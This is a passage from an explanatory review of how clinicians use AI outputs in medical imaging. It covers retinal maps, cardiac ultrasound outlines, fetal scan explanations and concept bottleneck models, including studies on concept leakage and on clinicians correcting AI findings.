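Six years after the original paper, another team tested whether the map helps the people who see it. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), 30 Moorfields optometrists diagnosed 30 patients from De Fauw's test set. For every patient, they had the OCT scan, a photograph of the retina and basic clinical information. They had no AI support for ten patients, saw only the system's diagnosis for another ten (label-only support), and saw both the diagnosis and the map for the remaining ten.

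The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided between diagnoses. In three of the ten cases in each set seen with AI, the AI's diagnosis disagreed with the reference diagnosis, which an ophthalmologist had made in person. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Optometrists saw | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 242 of 300 (81%) | | |
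| AI diagnosis | 224 of 300 (75%) | 199 of 210 (95%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| AI diagnosis and map | 204 of 300 (68%) | 174 of 210 (83%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

With the map, the optometrists gave five more correct answers when the AI was wrong and 25 fewer when it was right. The map had no significant effect on how often they agreed with a wrong diagnosis (p = 0.236), so the gain could easily be chance, but the loss was significant (p < 0.001). At these rates, the map would do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong in more than two thirds of cases. The rates would probably be different in a clinic, because the experiment had far more ambiguous cases, where a map is most likely to change someone's mind.

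Two patients account for 16 of the 25 lost answers. One had a healthy retina, which the AI diagnosed as normal. In the matched case without a map, 29 of the 30 optometrists agreed with the AI. With the map, seven diagnosed an epiretinal membrane, a thin film on the surface of the retina, probably because the map coloured in small areas of one. The other patient had dry macular degeneration, the form without leaking blood vessels. The AI diagnosed this correctly, and 29 optometrists gave the same diagnosis in the matched case without a map. But the map marked small pockets of fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which usually needs an urgent referral.

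The maps in these two cases were arguably correct. Carmichael and colleagues explain that the people who labelled the training scans had to mark every trace of a sign, even those too small to matter. The classification network learned from clinical diagnoses, so it could learn to disregard such traces. The optometrists could see the traces on the map but not how much weight the classification network gave them, because the bottleneck doesn't reveal how the network gets from map to diagnosis.

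Some of the lost answers may not have been errors. Carmichael and colleagues think even specialists could defend the alternative diagnosis in both cases, which makes the reference diagnosis uncertain. Still, hardly any of the optometrists chose the alternatives in the matched cases without a map, so the map seems to have changed their conclusions.

A more serious weakness is that each display had its own ten patients, matched by diagnosis and difficulty, so the 90 answers under "AI wrong" come from only three patients per display. One unusually hard or easy patient could change those percentages a lot. The optometrists also saw an average of the five maps, so they couldn't see the disagreement between maps that De Fauw's team had intended to reveal ambiguity. They chose a referral for each patient, but the main analysis covers only their diagnoses, so it is still unclear whether the map helps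 clinicians reject a wrong referral.

### When the fault comes after the map

A later trial suggests that errors in the step from map to referral may be common in practice. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, ran the Moorfields system on scans from patients whom high-street optometrists suspected of having retinal disease. The system could process the images of only 204 of the 396 participants. Among those, it recommended a referral for 96% of the patients who needed one, but also for about 80% of those who didn't. The 80% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 63% to 92%) because few patients in the trial didn't need a referral. For urgent referrals, the system caught 74% of the patients who needed one and correctly recommended no urgent referral for 90% of the rest.

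The system did worse than hospital specialists. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because it applies fixed rules where clinicians use judgement. If they are right, many of the unnecessary referrals may have come from accurate maps, and a clinician who inspected those maps would have found no errors in them. The clinician could still have rejected the referral, but only by deciding that the signs on the map didn't justify it, which is the judgement a specialist makes from the scan anyway. The trial can't show how often clinicians would do this, because none of them used the AI's output.

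Replacing the classification network with a rule that people can read can make the last step checkable. *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (2025) describes an AI that measures fluid on two successive scans of a patient with wet macular degeneration. It classes the disease as active if the fluid has increased beyond a fixed threshold, which is 0.001 mm³ for fluid within the retina and 0.002 mm³ for fluid beneath it. On 521 pairs of scans from two NHS services, 95.3% of the AI's "stable" verdicts were correct, compared with 81.6% of those made in routine care. A clinician can check the outline of the fluid and then see whether the increase passes the threshold. That might have prevented the confusion over small pockets of fluid in Carmichael's experiment, but the 2025 study compared the AI with clinicians and didn't test whether clinicians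 do better with it.

### Trust and understanding

The optometrists in Carmichael's study reported more trust in the AI after the ten cases with maps than after the ten with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.029), even though they had agreed with it less often when they saw the maps. Their confidence in their own diagnoses didn't change. Perhaps they valued seeing more of how the system worked and didn't notice that they were agreeing with it less.

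*Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) reports the study mentioned earlier in which clinicians often overestimated how well they understood a display. An interviewer showed 27 participants AI analyses of OCT scans and asked about their understanding and trust. The participants were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists, although Ud Din and colleagues describe them as ophthalmologists. The researchers included oncologists because the AI was meant to find eye damage from cancer drugs. Participants' actual understanding of the analyses varied across six types of output.

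In the same study, explanations lowered experienced clinicians' trust in the AI when it was wrong about a complex case, which is the right response. Less experienced clinicians reacted in different ways. But Wysocki and colleagues measured trust, which may not carry over to decisions. In Carmichael's experiment, the more experienced optometrists trusted the AI less than their colleagues did but were not significantly more accurate.

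### Fluid overlays and treatment decisions

Patients with wet macular degeneration need repeated injections into the eye for as long as the disease is active. Doctors judge activity largely by looking for fluid on OCT scans, but they often miss it. *Does real-time artificial intelligence-based visual pathology enhancement* (Holz, Abreu-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which physicians saw no activity in 380 of 2,286 readings where a central reading centre did. An overlay that colours the fluid and gives its volume should help doctors find it.

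Holz and colleagues designed the RAZORBILL study to find out. Six ophthalmologists would assess each scan twice, eight weeks apart, once with the overlay and once without, in varying order. The overlay came from a commercial system whose outlines matched human ones fairly well. The match scored between 0.67 and 0.82, depending on the type of fluid or swelling, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

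The overlay made almost no difference to the ophthalmologists' assessments in *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment* (Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues, 2026). The odds of identifying active disease were 1.078 times as high with the overlay as with the plain scan, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.229). The ophthalmologists also agreed with each other about as much with the overlay (0.416) as without it (0.402), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

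Holz and colleagues mainly measured how often readers called the disease active. That measure alone could hide a benefit, because an overlay that corrected equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms would leave the total unchanged. But those corrections should also have increased agreement between readers, and agreement didn't increase. The ophthalmologists may have ignored the overlay. Holz and colleagues expected readers to have their own definitions of activity, so the ophthalmologists may also have agreed about where the fluid was but disagreed about how much of it counts as active disease. In that case, showing them where the fluid was wouldn't have resolved most of their disagreement.

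RAZORBILL's overall results combine scans with good and bad overlays, so they can't show whether a bad overlay misled anybody. Two other recent studies don't answer this either, because they compare an AI's assessments with those that clinicians made independently: *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration* (Michl, Gerendas and colleagues, 2025) and *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026).

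No published study appears to measure what eye specialists do when the overlay itself is wrong. Carmichael's experiment comes closest, but it sorted cases by whether the AI's diagnosis was wrong, and a wrong diagnosis can come from a correct map. To test this, researchers would need to show specialists the same scans with inaccurate and accurate overlays, such as the maps De Fauw's system drew before and after retraining for the new scanner.

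## Heart and fetal ultrasound: outlines and landmarks that clinicians can correct

Eye specialists in the retinal studies looked at a map or an overlay and then made their own decision. Clinicians who work with heart ultrasound also routinely redraw the intermediate output. A sonographer, the specialist who takes ultrasound images, traces the inner wall of the heart's main pumping chamber on the screen, and a cardiologist then checks the outline and moves it where it looks wrong. When an AI draws the first outline, the cardiologist can correct it in the same software.

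### From an outline to a pumping fraction

The chamber is the left ventricle. Doctors want to know its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the full ventricle that it pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

An ultrasound image shows only a flat slice, so software has to estimate the volumes from an outline. In the *method of discs*, it cuts the outline crosswise into a stack of thin discs, usually 20, and adds up their volumes. With a single view of the heart, it treats each disc as a circle whose diameter d is the width of the outline at that height. For a ventricle of length L, this gives:

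volume = (π/4) × (L/20) × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₀²)

The software does this once for the moment when the ventricle is fullest and once for the moment when it is smallest.

Squaring the widths magnifies small tracing errors. Suppose a ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 60 ml when contracted, giving an ejection fraction of 50%. If the contracted outline is 5% too wide along its whole length, which here is less than 1 mm on each side, the calculated contracted volume is 66 ml and the ejection fraction is 45%. But if both outlines are 5% too wide, the calculated volumes are 132 ml and 66 ml, and the ejection fraction is still 50%.

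An outline that looks fine can still give an ejection fraction that is five percentage points off, while a loose outline can give the right value. An error of five points can affect treatment, since doctors use an ejection fraction of 35% as a threshold when they consider implanting a defibrillator.

One advantage of the outline over the retinal tissue map is that anyone can repeat the calculation from outline to result. The optometrists, by contrast, couldn't tell how much weight the retinal system gave to a small pocket of fluid.

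### Cardiologists reviewing outlines without knowing who drew them

He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, compared initial readings by an AI and by sonographers. They started with 3,769 heart ultrasound examinations from 2019 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and excluded 274 because the images were too poor for a sonographer to outline the ventricle. They randomly assigned 1,740 of the remaining examinations to the AI, which was trained on another hospital's videos, and the other 1,755 to a group of 25 sonographers.

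Ten cardiologists then reviewed the examinations, each of which came with one set of outlines. The cardiologists could change the ejection fraction by adjusting the outlines. The researchers counted a change of more than five percentage points as substantial.

| | AI drew the first outline | Sonographer drew the first outline |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the result at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
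| Cardiologist changed it substantially | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change, in percentage points | 2.79 | 3.77 |
| Change crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Average difference between final result and the 2019 report, in percentage points | 6.29 | 7.23 |

The blinding worked fairly well. After each examination, the cardiologists tried to guess who had drawn the outline. They were right in 32.3% of cases, wrong in 24.2%, and unsure in the other 43.4%. When they made a guess, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a scale where 0 is perfect blinding and 1 means everyone guesses correctly, the two groups scored 0.075 and 0.088. Researchers usually accept scores up to 0.2.

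The cardiologists corrected the outlines more often than the researchers had expected. When He and colleagues planned the size of the trial, they assumed that cardiologists would make substantial changes to 5% of AI readings and 8% of sonographer readings, but the actual rates were more than three times as high. By contrast, the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's mammogram experiment rarely looked at the attribute chart for long. This may be because cardiologists already adjust outlines as part of their work, and the result goes into the report.

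### Better outlines or less checking

The cardiologists made fewer substantial changes to the AI's readings, but that alone doesn't show they were better readings. A cardiologist who changes 17% of the readings could be fixing nearly all the errors in a set with few errors, or half the errors in a set with many.

Because of the blinding, the cardiologists mostly didn't know which outlines came from the AI, so they can't have deferred to it because it was an AI. They could still have looked less carefully at its outlines if these were smoother or more regular than a sonographer's. The time they saved could have come from moving the AI's outlines less or from inspecting them less.

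The cardiologists corrected the AI about twice as much on poor images, where one would expect it to do worst, which is a better clue that they were paying attention to the images. They changed its results by an average of 2.01 points on good images and 4.22 on poor ones. Their changes to the sonographers' results averaged 3.51 and 4.27 points, so the AI's advantage disappeared on poor images. The trial left out the very worst images.

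The comparison with the 2019 reports is the trial's most useful measure for separating the two explanations. Another cardiologist had written each report for the patient's care before the trial began. If the trial's cardiologists had simply let more errors through in the AI group, their final results should have been further from those reports in that group than in the sonographer group. They were about 0.9 points closer. Better first readings therefore seem the more likely explanation, although the 2019 reports are not a perfect standard and 0.9 points is small next to the typical disagreement of six or seven points.

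But this measure shows only that the AI's outlines were good, since a cardiologist who accepted them all without looking might also have ended up close to the 2019 reports. Comparing those reports directly with the first readings, before any cardiologist had changed them, would have been cleaner, but the main results compare the reports only with the final readings.

The cardiologists' checking also appears to have been incomplete in both groups. Their final results differed from the first reading by only about three or four points on average, but from the 2019 report by six or seven. If they had ignored the outline on the screen and traced their own, the two differences should have been more similar. He and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency for a first estimate to pull later judgements towards it. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as the two cardiologists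 measuring different heartbeats, but any anchoring would also pull a cardiologist towards a wrong outline.

The trial provides good evidence for letting an AI draw the first outline. It can't show how many bad outlines cardiologists catch, because the researchers didn't deliberately introduce any and had no agreed true value for each patient. It also can't isolate the effect of showing the outline, because no group saw the AI's ejection fraction without it. A future trial could answer both questions by shifting some outlines of the contracted heart by a known amount and giving some cardiologists only the resulting ejection fraction.

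### Outlines and properties in fetal scans

Before measuring a fetus, a sonographer must capture a *standard plane*, a prescribed slice through a part of the body such as the head, abdomen or thigh bone. A measurement from a tilted slice can be wrong even if the sonographer places every marker carefully.

*I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept bottleneck model that assesses whether a scan shows a proper standard plane. One network outlines the relevant structures. A second uses the outlines to estimate properties such as whether the angle is right, whether the image is symmetrical and how clearly each structure shows, on a scale from 0 to 10. A third classifies the scan from these properties alone. The researchers added the outlines because users had asked to see which part of the scan a judgement was based on.

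A sonographer can correct this model's outlines or its estimated properties. Moving an outline changes the estimated properties and possibly the verdict, while changing a property affects the verdict directly. The researchers trained each stage separately on the experts' labels for the previous stage to try to prevent *leakage*, in which the value for a property such as "symmetry" also carries information about the verdict that is unrelated to symmetry.

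The outlines are a weaker bottleneck than the properties. An outline contains no texture, which the model needs to judge image quality, so the second network receives the original image with everything outside the outlines faded out. Two scans with identical outlines can therefore get different results, and a sonographer who checks the outlines is checking only part of what the model used.

Lin and colleagues report that the model was more accurate on 2,666 images than equivalent models without concepts, and that corrections could improve its accuracy further. But a correction can help only if a clinician notices that one is needed.

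In a validation study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals evaluated a concept-based system for obstetric ultrasound and found its segmentation explanations useful in 72.4% of cases. Ud Din and colleagues, who describe the study in their review, rate its risk of bias as low.

The study doesn't appear to have measured whether clinicians caught the system's errors. The reviewers list it among studies of understanding and usefulness, but not among those that measured diagnostic accuracy, trust or automation bias. Usefulness ratings are a poor substitute, because a clinician might find a wrong outline useful if it looks convincing, or see no use in a correct one if the structure was already obvious.

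Of the 22 studies in the review that explicitly measured usefulness, 20 had positive results and two had mixed results. If clinicians rate nearly every kind of explanation as useful, including heatmaps that don't improve their decisions, the 72.4% figure is little reason to expect these outlines to improve decisions.

### Matching a scan to stored examples

The fetal-age system that Nicolson and colleagues tested estimates age from similarities between parts of a new scan of the fetal head and parts of scans stored from training. It doesn't outline anything. Its explanation, summarized in the instructions as "this looks like that", shows the stored examples with the matching regions highlighted.

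This explanation should be fairly faithful, because the model bases its estimate on these comparisons. The researchers simplified the model so that four examples would account for 80% of its reasoning on average. But adding the explanations to the estimates did not significantly reduce the clinicians' average error.

Results varied widely around that average among the ten clinicians. With the explanations, six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most had noticed that the algorithm was sometimes "completely off". Another clinician lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and stopped revealing its estimates, and that clinician's error grew by 4.4 days. The clinician who did worst had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusions.

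Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used these results to decide which staff should see the explanations.

An earlier pilot had suggested a larger benefit. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, tested a similar system with one clinician, whose average error fell by about 14 days, from 23.3 to 9.2. The ten clinicians in the later study improved by about 9 days on average when they had both the estimates and the explanations.

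Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations didn't match how sonographers think. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as head circumference and comparing the result with a growth chart. One participant complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, even though the new scan was in a different position. It is hard to tell whether such a match is wrong. The study didn't test outlines of the head, which would have given the sonographers a circumference to check.

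The study also measured whether clinicians relied on the model at the right times. An estimate of age is hardly ever exactly right, so the researchers compared the model with the clinician's own unaided estimate. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's new estimate was closer to the model's than the unaided one had been. Three outcomes are possible:

| Clinician's behaviour | Model was more accurate than the clinician | Model was not more accurate |
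|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Did not move towards the model | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a clinician's unaided estimate is 220. If the model's estimate is 206 and the clinician moves to 212, the clinician is relying on the model appropriately. If the model's estimate is 230 and the clinician moves to 225, the clinician is over-relying on it.

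Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% with the estimates alone to 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.3). With explanations, clinicians under-relied on the estimates, ignoring a better one, about twice as often as they over-relied on them.

However, a clinician could have scored well on this measure by copying the model every time, without checking anything. The model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 23.5 for the unaided clinicians, so it was probably closer to the truth on most scans. Two of the ten clinicians gave an age within the model's range every time, both with and without explanations. The study reports over-reliance as a share of all scans, but testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors would require the rate on only those scans where the model did worse than the clinician.

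The task also gave the clinicians little chance to improve on the model. They weren't trained to judge age by eye, and most would have done better by accepting the model's estimates. An explanation that helps someone reject bad advice is more useful when that person can reach a good answer alone.

### Boxes around a cleft lip

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, report that junior radiologists seldom followed wrong advice from an AI system that detects orofacial clefts, which are gaps in the lip or palate that form before birth. Average over-reliance was 9.8%. The radiologists saw the system's diagnosis together with boxes marking anatomical landmarks, such as the upper lip, the ridge of the gum and any cleft.

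The network that classifies each image receives features from the whole image as well as from inside the boxes, so the boxes are not a true bottleneck. A wrong box can contribute to a wrong diagnosis, but the diagnosis can also be wrong when every box is right.

Three junior radiologists diagnosed 3,168 fetuses without the system and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The average sensitivity of their majority verdict across the three possible diagnoses (healthy, cleft lip, and cleft lip with cleft palate) rose from 89.9% to 96.1%. But only 18 fetuses had a cleft lip alone, so each of them counts for almost two percentage points in that average, and three or four of them could account for the whole rise.

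The over-reliance figure also rests on few cases. The system was right 99.5% of the time, and the three radiologists' rates of 11.8%, 11.8% and 5.9% are consistent with following two, two and one of 17 wrong diagnoses. For a radiologist who followed two of those 17, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 36%.

It is also unclear what the over-reliance figure counts. Zhang and colleagues define appropriate reliance as how often a radiologist followed the AI when it was right. But they report rates of only 0.4% to 1.2% for radiologists who were right in more than 99% of cases with the AI's help, which can't be correct under that definition. Those numbers look more like the share of cases in which the AI corrected a radiologist's mistake. If the over-reliance figure also counts only changed answers, it leaves out every case where the radiologist had already made the same mistake as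 the AI.

Even if 9.8% is accurate, the boxes may not explain it, since no group saw the diagnosis without them. The AI's main error was to diagnose a cleft lip in a healthy fetus when a blurred image hid the upper lip. A false alarm at a known location is relatively easy to check, and the radiologists also knew that clefts are rare, so they might have rejected most of these diagnoses without the boxes.

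The boxes were much less reliable than the diagnoses. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.99 for locating the upper lip but only 0.42 for locating a cleft palate. Many correct diagnoses must therefore have come with faulty boxes, as with the retinal maps. At least 99.4% of the three juniors' final diagnoses were correct, so they evidently didn't reject a diagnosis whenever its box was faulty.

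The readers may not have inspected the boxes closely. They took 5.3 seconds per fetus on average with the system, down from 11.9 seconds without it. Each fetus had about five images, so they spent roughly one second on each image. Some of the time saved could come from having seen the same cases before, but a reader who spends a second on an image with several boxes is probably not checking each one.

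Landmarks may be more useful for teaching people what to look for. In a separate pilot, Zhang and colleagues gave radiologists and trainees practice cases with the correct diagnoses, and half also saw the system's boxes, image labels and recommendations. All then took tests without AI. On new cases, radiologists who had trained with the system were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those who had not (p = 0.01). Among the less experienced trainees, the difference was not significant. Each group had only six people, so this is modest evidence that landmarks help radiologists learn to read scans. Because the tests included no AI advice, they could not show whether landmarks help clinicians reject bad advice.

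## Knee X-rays: a grade computed from findings that can be corrected

A sonographer who disagrees with Lin and colleagues' fetal-scan model can change its assessment of a property such as symmetry, and the model updates its output. The best-known example of this design grades osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, in knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues built it to test whether a network could base its grade on the findings radiologists use without losing accuracy. Researchers had tried similar models on faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary networks soon outperformed them.

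### From an X-ray to a grade

Knee grading suits this approach because radiologists already look for findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones, and use them to assign a grade on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 examples from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects X-rays and clinical data from people at risk of the disease. Radiologists had scored ten findings as well as the grade. The researchers merged the two lowest grades, so their scale runs from 0 to 3.

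The model is y = f(g(x)). One network, g, estimates the ten scores from the X-ray x, and a much smaller network, f, computes the grade y from those scores alone. Researchers call the named findings *concepts*, and they call it an *intervention* when a user corrects one.

An invented example with only two findings shows what a correction does. Suppose that f is this formula:

grade = 0.4 + 0.9 × bone-spur score + 0.8 × joint-narrowing score

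The model gives a knee a spur score of 0 and a narrowing score of 1, so the grade is 0.4 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.2. A clinician sees spurs the model missed and changes the spur score to 2, which raises the grade to 0.4 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 3.0. The clinician only has to recognise a spur, and the model calculates its effect on the grade.

A finding can be worth listing even if it doesn't cause arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score could still make the grade more accurate.

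Developers can train the two networks in three ways. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the radiologists' scores from X-rays, and f separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' true scores. The developers then join the two, so in use f receives g's imperfect estimates, which it never saw in training. In *sequential* training, g learns first and f then learns from g's estimates, which lets f allow for g's usual mistakes. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising a combined error:

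total error = error in the grade + λ × error in the findings

The developers choose λ, and the smaller it is, the further the findings can depart from the radiologists' scores when that makes the grade more accurate.

The table gives each model's root mean square error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily, in grades.

| Training | What f learns from | Error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
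| Independent | Radiologists' true scores | 0.435 |
| Sequential | g's estimated scores | 0.418 |
| Joint (λ = 1) | g's scores, while g is still learning | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network with no findings | – | 0.441 |

Computing the grade from findings therefore did not reduce accuracy on knees, and neither did De Fauw's retinal maps. The models were less accurate than the ordinary network on a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The independent model named the wrong species in 24.0% of photographs and the joint model in 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

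### Corrections without mistakes

To estimate how much a radiologist's corrections could help, Koh and colleagues had software replace the model's scores for the findings with the true ones. The software replaced them in the same order for every X-ray, which the researchers had worked out on separate data. Replacing two of the ten scores reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections but the best once all ten scores had been corrected, which makes sense because its f had learned from true scores. Corrections helped less when f was a simple weighted sum, like the invented formula, than when it was a small three-layer network. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

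The knee simulation corresponds to a radiologist who rescores two findings on every X-ray and never makes a mistake. Because most of the "true" scores came from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they add that showing this would take careful studies with people. Knee grading is also an unusually favourable task because radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so a radiologist who rescored all ten findings would already have done most of the grading.

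The cancer-imaging simulation in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* replaced only the findings that the model had got wrong. The model's AUC changed as follows:

| | Model's own findings | Wrong findings corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

For breast masses, perfect correction lowered the share of malignant–benign pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order only from 17.5% to 16.4%. The gain was probably largest for lung nodules partly because the model was worst at recognising their features, so there was more to correct. The nodule result may also be inflated. The "diagnosis" was the median of readers' ratings of how malignant each nodule looked, and most of the true findings were also median ratings by radiologists, so correcting the findings gave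 the model information about the human impressions it was predicting.

Both simulations also supplied the true values, so nobody had to find the mistakes, which is the hard part in a clinic.

### When a score carries hidden information

Correcting a model's findings can make its diagnosis worse, even when every correction is right. Koh and colleagues saw this in a joint model trained with λ set to 0.01, which gave the accuracy of the findings very little weight. When they replaced the model's scores for the findings with the true ones, its error rose slightly.

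The likely reason is leakage, the extra information about the verdict that Lin and colleagues tried to keep out of their model's properties. If the list in the invented example lacks an important sign, such as deformed bone ends, a jointly trained model can learn to raise the other scores a little whenever it detects deformity, because this makes its grades more accurate.

This can produce a wrong grade beside correct findings. For example, a knee might have no spurs, a narrowing score of 1 and a true grade of 1, but the model mistakes a shadow for deformity. It passes a spur score of 0.45 and a narrowing score of 1.45 to the formula, which gives a grade of 1.97. The screen shows the scores rounded to 0 and 1, which are both right, so the clinician finds nothing to correct, but the model reports grade 2. A clinician who knew the formula might notice that scores of 0 and 1 should give 1.2,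 but nobody can do that check by eye when f is a network with several layers.

Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to make the grade wrong. For example, a knee might be deformed, with no spurs, a narrowing score of 1 and a true grade of 2. The model passes a spur score of 0.9 and a narrowing score of 1 to the formula, which correctly gives 2.01. The screen shows the spur score as 1. The clinician sees that there are no spurs and changes the score to 0. This lowers the grade to 1.2, because the spur score also contained the model's only record of the deformity.

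Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a more serious example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using findings such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope. But treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the findings. If the model encodes hints of spread in the tumour grade, an oncologist who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

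Researchers recognised the problem within a year of Koh's paper. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heatmaps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image unrelated to it. Heatmaps alone are weak evidence, but Mahinpei and colleagues reached a related conclusion by another method the same year. They showed that when a model passes on probabilities or other continuous values instead of a plain yes or no, the second stage can extract extra information from them.

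Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower the model's accuracy and often raises it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a person is male and whose value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. In an experiment on artificial data, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that would have looked equally good to a hospital checking only the usual accuracy figures, since each was about 99% accurate on both the concepts and the final answer. When given the true concepts, one model did as well as possible, while the other scored 30 percentage points lower.

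Parisini and colleagues propose a leakage score that can tell such models apart. For finding i, it is:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis y before anyone knows the findings. I(cᵢ, y) is how much of that uncertainty the true finding removes, and I(ĉᵢ, y) is how much the model's value for it removes. If the true spur score removes 30% of the uncertainty about the grade and the model's spur score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15. Across eight tests, models with higher average leakage scores lost more accuracy when given true concepts, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The weakest correlation was on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical images in the set.

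Other researchers have started to measure leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, uses Parisini's score. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed a similar measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) but tested it mainly on synthetic data.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler test. The researchers trained models to sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts, which let them control exactly which concepts mattered. One was a type of concept bottleneck model designed to work without human concept labels. It was 71.9% accurate when another AI had labelled the concepts for training, but replacing its uncertain concepts with the correct values reduced this to 53.6%, little better than guessing. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded the model's own concept values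 to yes or no, without changing any of its answers about the concepts. The model must have been relying on information in the exact values that the yes-or-no answers didn't contain. They saw the same fall after corrections on two real datasets.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two stages independently and passing only yes-or-no values from the first to the second. This reduces accuracy when the list of findings is incomplete. On the skin-lesion images, Parisini and colleagues could predict the diagnosis from the true findings with 99.9% accuracy, but this fell to 84.0% when they removed a large part of the list. They advise developers to check how well a network can predict the diagnosis from the true findings before building anything. If no network can do this well, and nobody can add the missing findings, they think the task is unsuitable for this kind of model.

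### A case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this advice would rule out most real tasks, because real lists of findings are nearly always incomplete. A model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people want an inaccurate model, however easy it is to inspect. The paper therefore recommends *benign leakage*, in which the model uses information beyond the list but keeps it separate from the part of each concept that a user can change.

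To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training step in which the developer inserts the true concepts and penalises the model if its final answer is still wrong. The penalty pushes the model to respond properly to corrected values and to store the extra information where corrections won't erase it.

The main test used bird photographs and only 22 of the attributes. A strict model that could use only these attributes identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A leaky model with the same 22 attributes and 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%, and it recognised the attributes about as well as the strict one. Corrections also improved the leaky model, and after several it was more accurate than the strict model with every attribute corrected.

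Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' most important attributes. For a typical species, the leaky model's top five included 4.3 of the strict model's top five, compared with only 2.0 for a leaky model without the extra training step. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections.

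These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. They also show how much accuracy a strict design can lose, since corrections would have to remove about half of the strict model's errors to match the leaky model's uncorrected accuracy.

The argument is weaker when the purpose is to catch errors. Espinosa Zarlenga says that a strict model with an incomplete list offers at best the same partial explanation as a leaky one. But if a strict model gets all 22 attributes right and the answer wrong, the fault must be in the list or in the step from the list to the answer. In the leaky model, the fault could also be in any of 500 unnamed values, which a clinician can't check and which could contain a shortcut such as the age-based one in Jabbour's trial. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general.

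Koh and colleagues found some evidence that named concepts protect against shortcuts. They trained models on pictures in which each bird species always appeared against the same type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. The joint model, which is the most open to leakage, did as well as the independent one, so leakage doesn't always make a model rely on the shortcut again.

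### Correctors who make mistakes

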